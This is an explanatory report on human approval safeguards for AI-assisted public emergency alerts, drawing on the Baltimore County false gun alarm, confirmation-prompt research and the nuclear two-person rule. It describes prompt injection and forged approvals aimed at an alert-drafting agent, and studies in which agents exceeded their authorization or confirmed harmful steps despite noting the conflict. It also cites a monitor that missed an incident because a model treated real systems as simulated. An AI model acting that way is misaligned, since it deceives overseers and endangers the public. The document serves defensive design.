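Human review, the usual safeguard against a machine's mistakes, can fail even when the reviewer catches the mistake. In October 2025, trained staff in Baltimore County, Maryland, rejected a false AI alarm within about two minutes, but police with guns drawn still confronted a student.

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, an AI system that searches footage from about 9,500 cameras for guns. It is a detector rather than an agent because it notifies people and leaves the decision to them. On the evening of October 20, it flagged a student outside Kenwood High School who had been holding a bag of chips. The company blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's inspector general for education instead attributed the alarm to the position and angle of the student's hand.

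The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police department representative had canceled it. According to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), a cancellation means nobody takes further action, and other staff receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes." Kenwood's principal, who was one of those staff, was unaware of the cancellation and reported the alert at 7:17 to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

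The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and zoomed in on the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

The reviewers made the right decision, but it did not bind the people who had received the alarm. The alarm had already reached fifteen people, ten of them in the police department, and any of them could start a response by phone. The description that reached patrol officers mentioned a person with a weapon but left out that the report came from a disputed camera image that safety staff had rejected. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports on the officers' doubts about the alarm.

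The harm in this case came from somebody who took a canceled alarm seriously. Staff could also stop paying attention to alerts, since fewer than 1% of the thousands of Omnilert alerts the district had received since 2023 required a call to law enforcement. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and have staff use the Omnilert app so that everyone sees the same display. Investigators could not confirm that administrators had received the in-person training the district described, because there were no attendance logs.

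The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that the company called the alarm a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. That is a fair description of the detector, but the arrangement around it was seriously flawed. An alert center would have the same weakness if it circulated an agent's drafts to other staff for information while one official decided whether to send them, because a colleague with access to the alerting software could send a draft that the official had just rejected.

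### False reports and planted instructions

Nobody in Baltimore County was trying to cause an alarm, but a hoaxer or attacker could do so deliberately through the emergency calls, emails and social media posts that an agent reads. This could lead to a false alert in two ways.

The simpler deception is a false report of a hazard. For example, several accounts might post that a tanker is leaking chlorine near a shopping center. The agent treats the matching posts as confirmation, drafts an evacuation warning, marks the area it covers and sends it. The agent has followed its instructions, and no rule about authorization would catch the problem. The staged phone call put Hawaii's officer in much the same position. The remedy is to count posts that repeat one rumor as a single source and to require confirmation from a source the hoaxer does not control, such as a fire crew at the scene.

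An agent can also be misled by instructions hidden in the material it reads, which is usually called prompt injection. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which text has authority. An attacker could therefore send the alert center a damage report with a sentence telling the agent to issue a warning. A subtler version is a forged notice that the emergency manager has already approved the alert, with no instruction to the agent.

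Zhang and colleagues tested models on 87 matched pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version contained planted text and the other contained an ordinary pressure, such as a vague instruction. The table shows how often each model exceeded its authorization.

| Model | With planted text | With ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 21.6% |
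| GLM 5.3 | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| All four | 17.6% | 23.5% |

Ordinary pressure did more damage than attacks, which suggests that an authority should worry about unclear instructions from its own staff at least as much as hackers. But the comparison understates what a determined attacker could do, because the planted texts were fixed in advance, while a real attacker can rewrite a message after each failure and needs to succeed only once.

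A second agent reading the same planted text might also be fooled, a shared error discussed under "How much a second approver adds." Anthropic found a related weakness in one of its automated monitors, which would have missed the most serious incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated.

Forged approvals are easier to stop than false hazard reports. If the software accepts approvals only through a channel that the public cannot write to, a sentence in an email cannot count as an approval, even if it convinces the agent. Hazard reports cannot be restricted in the same way, because an alert center has to accept reports from the public. (A study of how five models handled withdrawn approvals is covered under "Making sure that what is sent is what was approved.")

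None of these studies tested an agent in alert origination software. FEMA's separate test system would make that fairly safe to try, provided that the testers checked the connection themselves rather than relying on the agent's report. They could give the agent a recorded drill, a real warning for another state, a rumor and a forged approval, then count which messages reached the gateway. They would also need to include genuine emergencies, because an agent that never sends anything would pass every other part of the test.

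## Test modes, templates and confirmation screens

Testing an agent on a separate system is safe only as long as practice alerts stay on that system. In Hawaii and Ontario, keeping practice alerts separate from real ones depended largely on the operator noticing what was on the screen. A final prompt was meant to catch anything the operator missed, but it failed both times, for different reasons.

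### Slips and mistakes

Research on human error distinguishes slips from mistakes. The design researcher Don Norman, in *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), defined a slip as an error in which the person's intention was proper but the result did not match it. For example, an operator means to open the test template but clicks the live one beneath it. In a mistake, the operator does what they intended, but the intention is wrong because they have misunderstood the situation.

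A confirmation prompt lets people compare what they are about to do with what they meant to do. This can expose a slip, where the two differ, but rarely a mistake, where they match, as they apparently did in Hawaii. Software still has to guard against both. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) points out that Hawaii's design could easily have led to slips even if the false alert was a mistake.

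People find it hard to notice their own mistakes. Norman (2013), in *The Design of Everyday Things*, explains that people who misjudge a situation usually have considerable evidence for their view and interpret new events to fit it. Sometimes nobody reconsiders until a new shift arrives that doesn't share the assumption. Outside information would help, such as from a call to whoever reported the hazard, but a yes-or-no prompt doesn't provide any.

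Confirmation prompts can also fail to catch slips. *Human Error*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Alberta, includes a joke in which a user asks to remove a file named "masterpiece," confirms twice, and then says "oops." The user was sure about removing a file but had not checked which file. Similarly, if an alert prompt has no map, a user can confirm the alert without checking where it will go.

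### Two modes that look alike

A mode is a state of the software that determines what an action does. *Reading 4* (2017), MIT course notes on interface design, gives the example of Caps Lock, which changes whether a key types a lowercase or capital letter. A mode error is the right action in the wrong mode, and the notes class it as a slip. In alerting software, the same send button may reach a whole province or nobody, depending on which window it is in.

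People who make a mode error don't check which mode they are in, because they have no reason to doubt it. MIT therefore recommends putting the mode indicator where their attention already is. An officer filling in a form could overlook Ontario's mode labels, just as typists overlook the Caps Lock light.

Mode errors can also cause missed alerts. An operator who is unknowingly in training mode could write a real warning, press send, see a message that the alert has gone out, and move on. This mistake would be harder to discover than Ontario's because no phones would sound.

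### How people stop reading warnings

When a prompt appears often, users learn to dismiss it as part of the action. MIT describes people who press Delete and then OK without reading the question. The Government of Ontario found that the prompts in the province's training system largely mimicked the live ones, so officers who practiced sending alerts also practiced clicking through warnings. The final password added little protection, because officers used the same one to log in to either system.

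Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this problem. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

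The testers blocked the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation during the session can explain only part of the misses, because about five in six testers missed the command even near the start. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the beginning, which may explain part of the decline.

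Emergency managers would probably do better than people working in a test environment with nothing personal at stake, and they would see far fewer live prompts. But a center that practices at every shift change, twice a day, goes through 50 practice prompts in under a month. Spreading those prompts over several people and many days may weaken the effect, though the experiment didn't test this.

Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated checker, which blocked 89% of them and did not get worse in longer sessions. This is a good reason to let software filter out obvious errors before a person reviews anything. But *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, reports that an earlier version of the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In those misses, it usually recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. Anthropic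 still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

### What people approve when an agent asks

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% it reported earlier. Most of the requests are probably safe, so even a careful reviewer might approve nearly all of them. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The comparison is imperfect, since rejecting a plan is often just a way to ask for changes, but it suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can judge as a whole than with an isolated command.

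Many users stop reviewing agents' actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' use of files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A prompt that lists evacuation zone numbers without the towns or the population would have the same defect.

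Of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and the true figures may well be worse.

Emergency managers are not programmers, so an experiment with people from outside the software industry may be a better guide. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Their judgment varied widely with the action. When the agent tried to phone an airport unasked, 30 of 34 allowed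 it, but only 7 of 34 let it post publicly that they were traveling.

Another group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules first and then saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, against 40.3% in the first group. These rates are not strictly comparable, because participants whose rules banned an action never saw a prompt for it. Even so, an authority should not assume that people will consider prompts carefully just because they are rare.

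Reviewers can also be confident and wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes produced plausible but defective work. The participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while remaining highly confident. Someone reviewing an alert could similarly miss a neatly drawn polygon around the wrong neighborhood, because it causes no visible failure.

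An agent that operates existing alert software through its ordinary screens may itself answer the "Are you sure?" prompt. *SEAM* (2026) tested such agents on tasks in which a fact about a person made the final step harmful. The agents recognized the harm when asked directly at the confirmation page, but when left to continue, they often confirmed anyway, in some cases after noting the conflict in their reasoning. An authority that wants a human decision must therefore send the request to a person through a route that the agent cannot use.

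### Remedies and their evidence

Separate environments are the best protection against mode errors because they don't depend on anyone's attention. If the practice application has only a test certificate, no series of clicks in it can produce a live alert. Separation matters even more for an agent, because Anthropic's models readily explained away signs that they were on real systems. The FCC's Intergovernmental Advisory Committee, in *Advisory Recommendation No. 2019-4* (2019), called for regular tests in a closed environment such as FEMA's test lab. The case for separation rests on logic and on what went wrong in Hawaii and Ontario, not on a controlled trial in alert centers. Staff may still need to check that the live system works, as Ontario's did every shift, but an automatic connection test that can't send alerts could check this instead.

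Where one program must have both test and live modes, MIT suggests temporary modes and commands that exist in only one mode. For example, live access could expire after each alert so that nobody leaves it open in another window, but this would require an extra login during a fast-moving emergency. Visibly different screens avoid the extra login, but the evidence for them is weaker, since Ontario's test and live screens already differed in color.

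Drill labels in templates limit the damage if a practice message is sent to the public by mistake, because people would at least read "EXERCISE." They are less reliable at preventing the mistake, as Hawaii's contradictory recording showed. The advisory committee recommended standardized drill messages, which would avoid such contradictions. Labels also create a risk that somebody who adapts a drill template in a real emergency will forget to delete the label, and residents may then ignore a genuine warning. Software can easily check for a leftover label before a live alert goes out.

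There is better evidence for prompts that state the consequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless in isolation. For example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved recipient, but several steps earlier it filled that file with data the user had told it not to share. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four screens, and half of the requests were unsafe.

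| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

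Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing it around the consequence may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the difference could plausibly range from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also rejected slightly more legitimate requests, which in an alert center would mean blocking real warnings.

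A confirmation prompt that says "This will reach 10 million people" works well for a warning about one wildfire because the number is obviously wrong. It would be less useful for catching an error that leaves the audience about the right size, such as a polygon drawn around the wrong town. Still, a figure that changes with each alert is probably harder to overlook than a fixed sentence like those in Ontario's live prompts.

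Typed confirmation slows people down. Microsoft's design guidance recommends separating destructive commands from others and requiring several actions to complete them. Ontario's password was one such extra action, and it failed. Typing the name of the target town would at least make the operator read something specific to that alert, but they could copy the name from the screen without checking whether it was the right town. This idea is untested in alert centers.

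A prompt could catch a mistake only if it asks a question that staff cannot answer without checking the source. Washington's software could have required staff to enter which coasts the tsunami bulletin covered. Hawaii's could have asked who at Pacific Command had confirmed the launch when staff called back. The evidence for such questions is indirect. Dissanayake and colleagues point to earlier research on "cognitive forcing" as a response to overreliance on AI systems. This technique makes people engage with a problem before or while they receive the system's help. Staff in a hurry might invent an answer, so the software should let them state that they could not check.

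### An approval screen for an evacuation warning

Suppose, in the earlier example, that two people report smoke "by the school on Mill Road" at about 2 a.m. The AI agent guesses that they mean the northern of the two schools and drafts an evacuation warning. The duty manager, in bed, gets a prompt that reads "Send evacuation warning? Yes/No" and doesn't show that the agent guessed which school they meant.

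A better screen could look like this:

| Part of the screen | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Consequence | "LIVE ALERT. This tells about 4,200 people to leave home now." |
| Source evidence | Two calls, with recordings and times. No fire crew has confirmed the location. |
| Map | The polygon, both schools and the callers' positions |
| Wording | The full message as it will appear on a phone |
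| Uncertainty | "The callers did not say which school. This draft assumes the northern one." |
| Source check | "Who confirmed the location, and which school did they name?" |
| Decision | Send, change the area, ask for more information, reject this draft, or close the incident without an alert |

The alerting software should calculate the audience size and draw the map from the outgoing message. If the agent supplied them, they could simply repeat its error. (Keeping the agent from altering the screen comes up under "Making sure that what is sent is what was approved.")

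The confirmation screen needs to show the original evidence because a summary may already include the agent's guess. "Two reports of fire at North Mill School" would look like confirmation, even if neither caller named the school in the recordings. The callers may also be neighbors looking at the same smoke. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking every statement on the screen to its source records and stating what evidence is missing, which is why the missing fire crew has its own line.

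The uncertainty line should include only doubts that could change the alert, because managers would soon start skipping a long list of routine caveats. Even a good line may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company used a design that displayed an agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. The source check is therefore based on the stated uncertainty, so that the manager has to resolve the doubt or acknowledge that they can't. The answer to the check should not appear anywhere else on the screen.

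The draft should not change while the manager is reading it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that people supervising an agent on a split screen had to divide their attention between its plan and its actions, and often missed rapid changes. If a third call comes in, the software should tell the manager and offer a new version for approval, leaving the old one unchanged.

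The manager also needs to be able to edit the agent's polygon. If the fire crew confirms the northern school but says only the streets east of it are in danger, the manager can narrow the polygon and immediately see the new audience size. If nobody can reach the crew and the fire is spreading quickly, widening the area to include both schools may be safer. A manager who could only accept or reject the polygon would have to choose between sending a bad alert and delaying the warning.

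Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach, so the confirmation screen needs a button for each. If the manager rejects only the draft, the agent should revise it. If the reported fire turns out to be a licensed bonfire, the agent should stop and not submit another version of the alert. Claude Code's automatic mode goes back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, and an alert center could similarly have a person take over the drafting after repeated rejections.

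In Hossain and colleagues' study, the screen organized around the consequence took a median of 17 seconds longer than the plainest one. That is a short delay for an evacuation warning, although phoning the fire crew would take longer. The same delay would be far too long for an earthquake alert, because people may have only seconds to take cover.

An authority could test its own version by adapting Anthropic's experiment. During drills on the test system, it could replace some of the agent's drafts with flawed ones and count how many the managers catch. Some of the flawed drafts should have a false statement in the consequence or uncertainty line. Every summary in Hossain and colleagues' experiment was accurate, so it is unknown whether reviewers would notice an error in the part of the screen they rely on most.

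## The two-person rule in nuclear command

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people reviewing alone approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best approval screen. The obvious remedy is to require a second person, as Hawaii began to do after its false missile alert. Nuclear forces have relied on a two-person rule for decades, and the US Air Force has published enough of its rules to show what it requires of the second person and which errors the arrangement cannot catch.

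### What the Air Force requires

The U.S. Air Force calls its rule the two-person concept. Its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) aims to "minimize and detect opportunities for a lone individual to perform an incorrect act" or an unauthorized procedure on a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. An earlier version, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), aimed to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" do so. The newer wording is more realistic, because one person may still have a brief opportunity to act before a colleague notices.

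A team consists of at least two people. The commander must authorize them, and their supervisor must verify that each of them:

- holds certification under the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, which screens people for nuclear duties and continues to monitor them;
- knows the safety and security requirements of the task;
- can promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure;
- has completed the required training;
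- has a formal assignment to the task.

The ability to detect a wrong act matters most for alerting, because a colleague who cannot recognize one offers little protection. Team members must also immediately try to stop a wrong act, and must report it. In Hawaii, the alert went out even though other officers were present.

The Air Force also bars two people with only interim certification from forming a team, and a guard who controls entry to a protected area may not team up with somebody inside it. Interim certification concerns reliability screening more than experience, but a similar rule against pairing new officers would have helped in Ontario, where both officers on duty were new.

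The rule applies mainly in no-lone zones, areas where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. A violation occurs when a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, even if they touched nothing. Anyone who detects a violation must report it. The Air Force allows team members to lose sight of each other briefly if the task requires it and neither has a chance to do anything wrong. If three or more people are present, one may use a lavatory inside the zone, provided that the others know where that person is and the lavatory gives no access to the weapon.

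A team may depart from the two-person rule if the safety rules for that weapon specifically allow it, or if an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or the weapon's security. War plan exercises do not count as emergencies, so a crew cannot drop the rule to make a drill more realistic. A separate exception for maintenance relies on two locks, and no team member may know both combinations.

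The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) prohibits anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a valid, properly authenticated order, even in an emergency. A fire might justify leaving one person alone with a weapon for a few minutes, but it would not justify launching one.

### From the president's order to a launch

Public sources describe the launch of a land-based Minuteman III missile roughly as follows.

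1. **Warning.** If sensors detect a possible attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and senior military leaders, who describe the threat and the options.
2. **Decision.** A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine in half that time. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide.
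3. **Identification.** The president chooses a plan and proves their identity to the Pentagon with codes from a card they carry. The order then goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.
4. **Authentication.** Two officers in an underground launch control center receive the order. Both must authenticate it before they enable any missile, which means preparing it to accept a launch command, or launch one. One of the two may sleep during a quiet shift, but both must be awake whenever the container of authentication materials is unlocked with the materials inside.
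5. **Launch command.** The officers enter the unlocking codes and turn their keys or switches together. Wellerstein's short primer *Two-man rule* (2018) explains that the two keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed.
6. **Other crews.** A squadron has five launch control centers for its 50 missiles. Each crew's launch command counts as one vote, and votes from two centers launch the missiles without further delay. A single vote starts a timer, which the Air Force sets to at least 30 minutes so that other crews can notice the command and block it.

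If two officers conspired to launch a missile, the other crews could still block it. At least two centers must normally be able to monitor each missile and block its launch. If only one can, both members of its crew must stay awake, and in normal conditions the center may hold only the code that blocks a launch. Crews who see signs of an unauthorized launch command must start blocking it immediately.

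The timer also lets a lone surviving crew carry out a genuine order, after a delay, if an attack has destroyed every other center.

### Coded locks

Requiring two keys prevents one officer from launching a missile alone, but it does not stop two officers who agree to act without an order, or a thief who has stolen a bomb. Coded locks address those threats. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) describes permissive action links, mechanisms that prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon without entering an authorized code. Some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The United States began fitting the links in the early 1960s, first to its weapons in Europe.

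Minuteman missiles rely on codes in a similar way, and the people who handle those codes are also subject to a form of the two-person rule. The Air Force forbids any individual, courier team or installation team from having a combination of codes and devices that would reveal the information needed to enable or launch a weapon.

A coded lock gives no protection if everyone knows the code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the missiles' unlocking code at eight zeros until 1977 because commanders worried that a real code could delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. The alleged motive is plausible whichever account is right, and two approvers in an alerting office might share a password for the same reason, so that neither has to wait for the other.

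### An authentic order can still be a bad one

All these procedures check whether an order came from the president and whether the crew is carrying it out correctly, but not whether the order is wise. The president alone can order the use of US nuclear weapons and needs no one's agreement. Military leaders can advise the president and must not carry out an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to discussion and changes to the order more often than to refusal.

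In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. Launch crews had no way to check, because a crew that could reject an authentic order might also fail to carry out a justified one.

The policy of sole authority dates from 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. In a recent poll, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with it. Some members of Congress want the president to consult them before using nuclear weapons first. Participants in this debate generally agree that an incoming attack would leave no time for consultation, but first use may well leave time for a second opinion. The time available before a public alert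 varies just as widely by hazard.

A second approver for public alerts needs to check more than a launch officer does. If they only confirm that the emergency manager requested the alert, they will stop an impostor but not a manager's mistake. For example, Washington's tsunami bulletin was authentic, but staff sounded the sirens on the wrong coast.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one goal tend to weaken the other. Air Force doctrine describes a similar "usability paradox," in which weapons must be usable enough to convince an enemy that they might be used, but not so usable that one person or a mechanical error could set them off.

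Suppose, for illustration, that each approver wrongly accepts 1% of mistaken alerts and is unreachable 5% of the time. If an office requires one approval, 1% of the mistaken alerts it reviews go out, and 5% of real ones are held up. If it requires two, and the approvers' errors and absences are independent, only 0.01% of the mistaken alerts it reviews go out (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). But almost 10% of real alerts are held up, because both people have to be reachable (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975).

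If the approvers all make the same errors, requiring more than one of them adds delay without catching more errors. Real approvers share some errors but not all, and the next section covers measurements of how much a second check catches.

Launch crews reduce the "always" problem by keeping people on duty around the clock and by letting several centers stand in for one another. Many alerting authorities cannot do the same. The balance of risks also differs. An unjustified nuclear launch could be the worst event in history, so considerable inconvenience is justified to prevent one. A false evacuation order is serious, but a missed one can kill more people, and alerting authorities must decide whether to issue an order far more often than any president must decide whether to launch.

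### Two false warnings of nuclear attack

The rule for launch crews would help little if false information persuaded the president to order an attack. On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the Pentagon and other command centers showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on higher alert, and fighter planes and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers meanwhile checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles, and concluded within minutes that the warning was false. Data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system.

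On June 3, 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, and the displays at different command centers did not match. The fault returned three days later, and engineers traced it to a computer chip that reportedly cost 46 cents. NORAD continuously sent test messages to check its communication lines. These had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

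In both cases, officers exposed the errors by going back to the sensors that had supposedly detected the attack. Asking another officer to look at the same screen would have achieved little. The US warning system still depends on this kind of sensor check, known as dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes it as the use of two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. A fault that produces a false warning in one is unlikely to produce the same warning in the other at the same time.

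Both false warnings also began with testing. After the 1979 warning, NORAD built a separate facility so it would no longer have to run tests on the live system. After the 1980 warning, it removed the mention of a missile attack from its line-test message. Ontario's practice templates created a similar risk 40 years later.

### Can extra safeguards cause accidents?

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied these and other incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that adding safeguards to a complicated system can make it more dangerous, because each new part can fail or interact with the rest in ways nobody foresaw. The 1980 warning fits this argument well, since the messages that caused it existed only to check that the warning system worked.

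Sagan's best-known example is the crash of a B-52 bomber carrying four nuclear bombs near Thule Air Base in Greenland in January 1968. The crew had been monitoring the base's early warning radar so that, if contact with the base failed, commanders could tell whether the cause was a broken link or a Soviet strike. If the plane had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as they would have in an attack, so the safeguard itself could have caused a false warning.

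In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan identified three ways in which backups can backfire:

- One part's failure can bring down the others. An extra guard, for example, may turn out to be a thief. If each guard has a 1% chance of being one, a team of five has about a 5% chance of including at least one, and a team of ten has almost a 10% chance.
- People may do less because they expect a colleague to catch any problem.
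- An organization that feels safer may take bigger risks, such as driving faster after fitting better brakes.

As with guards, the way an office adds people affects the risk of a false alert. If ten employees can each send an alert alone, any of the ten could send a false one. Requiring any two of them to agree keeps one careless or malicious employee from doing so alone.

Researchers who study organizations with unusually few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, credit backups, constant training and a culture in which junior staff can report problems. Sagan presented their work as a rival, optimistic theory. One of them, Todd La Porte, replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that they had described how some organizations achieve high reliability and had never claimed that these practices guarantee it.

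Others point out that there has never been an accidental nuclear detonation or unauthorized launch. That is reassuring but limited evidence, because a system with a small yearly chance of catastrophe could easily go several decades without one. Sagan believed luck had played a part.

The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 offer evidence for both sides. Testing arrangements caused them, and independent sensors exposed them before anyone fired a missile. The more convincing conclusion is that a new safeguard helps if it can fail separately from the system it checks. A second AI agent that reads the first one's summary would not meet that condition, nor would a tired colleague looking at the same map. An extra approver can also make the first person less attentive, so an authority should test whether the pair catches more errors than one person alone.

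### What governments have promised about human control

Militaries are now adding AI to the systems that support nuclear decisions, which raises the question of whether a machine could replace one of the two people the rule requires. The US government stated in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In a defense law for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the requirement for positive human action to carry them out.

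In 2024, the United States and China affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether either country has acted on that statement. In a declaration on November 19, 2026, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

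These are political statements, and outsiders cannot verify most of them. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow AI launching a weapon by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) recommends that every nuclear-armed country review its systems with AI in mind.

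The statements also differ in scope. The joint US-Chinese wording covers the decision to use a weapon, while the US policy of 2022 also covers the information that leads up to it. The broader version is much stronger, because a president who makes the final choice after an AI system has misread the radar data has only formal control. The same is true of an emergency manager who approves an agent's alert after reading only the agent's summary.

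### What carries over to public alerts

An alerting authority could adopt the two-key design fairly directly. The software would not send an alert until two people had approved it with separate credentials, ideally on separate devices. An agent could prepare the alert but would hold neither credential. If it could use both, it could bypass the two-person requirement, as a single officer could if both keys were within reach.

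The requirement that each person be able to detect a wrong act also applies to public alerts, and may be harder to meet. The authority should name approvers in advance, and they should know how to read a polygon, recognize the live system and interpret a hazard bulletin. The Air Force's rule would not accept an official who has never used the alerting software, though a rule that demands only two signatures might.

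An AI agent is better used as an additional check that can stop an alert than as a replacement for one of the two human approvers. It might be good at detecting some errors, such as noticing that a warning covers Alaska and not Washington. But the Air Force accepts people partly on the basis that their behavior will be continually monitored, and an agent's behavior can change with a new model version or a different framework. Two copies of the same model should never count as two approvers, because they are too likely to make the same errors.

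If the watch center in Hawaii had required an authentication code that drill organizers could not supply, the staged call would have failed the check regardless of the recording's content. Such codes work only for reports from known institutions. A resident who calls about smoke has no code, so reports from the public still need independent confirmation.

The missile forces' testing rules are stricter than those of any alert center described so far. To test a launch without firing a missile, the Air Force replaces operational launch codes with test codes and electrically disconnects the test sites' command circuits from the other sites. Two people who did not set up the test site then inspect it, and they must inspect it again if anyone later enters the launch tube. An alerting authority could have someone outside the exercise team confirm that an agent has only test credentials, and repeat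 the check after any change to the agent's settings.

The single-vote timer may be the most useful idea because it deals with an approver who does not answer. Suppose the manager on duty has approved an evacuation alert, but the second approver is asleep. The software could start a countdown, notify every other qualified official in the county, and send the alert when time runs out unless one of them blocks it. Thirty minutes would be far too long for a fast-moving fire, so the authority would have to set the delay according to the hazard. It would also have to accept that, if nobody else is awake, the alert will go out without a second check.

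## How much a second approver adds

A second approver can catch only the false alerts that the first one approves. The benefit depends on how often the same alert fools both approvers. A formula relates that rate to how often each is wrong alone.

### The chance that both are wrong

Suppose each approver passes a false alert with probability p. If their errors are independent, both pass it with probability p². The correlation r describes how much their errors coincide, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for approvers who always err on the same alerts. It equals the excess of joint errors over p², divided by the largest excess possible. Two approvers who always err together both err with probability p, so the largest excess is p − p², or p(1 − p). If P is the chance that both pass the alert, then r = (P − p²) / (p(1 − p)), and rearranging gives:

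P = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each approver has a 1% chance of error (p) and their errors are independent, the chance that both err is 0.01%, as in the earlier illustration. If their errors have a correlation (r) of 0.3, that chance rises to 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099, or about 0.31%, which is about 31 times as high.

| Correlation r | False alerts that both pass | Share of the first approver's errors that the second catches |
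|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 40% |
| 1 | 1% | None |

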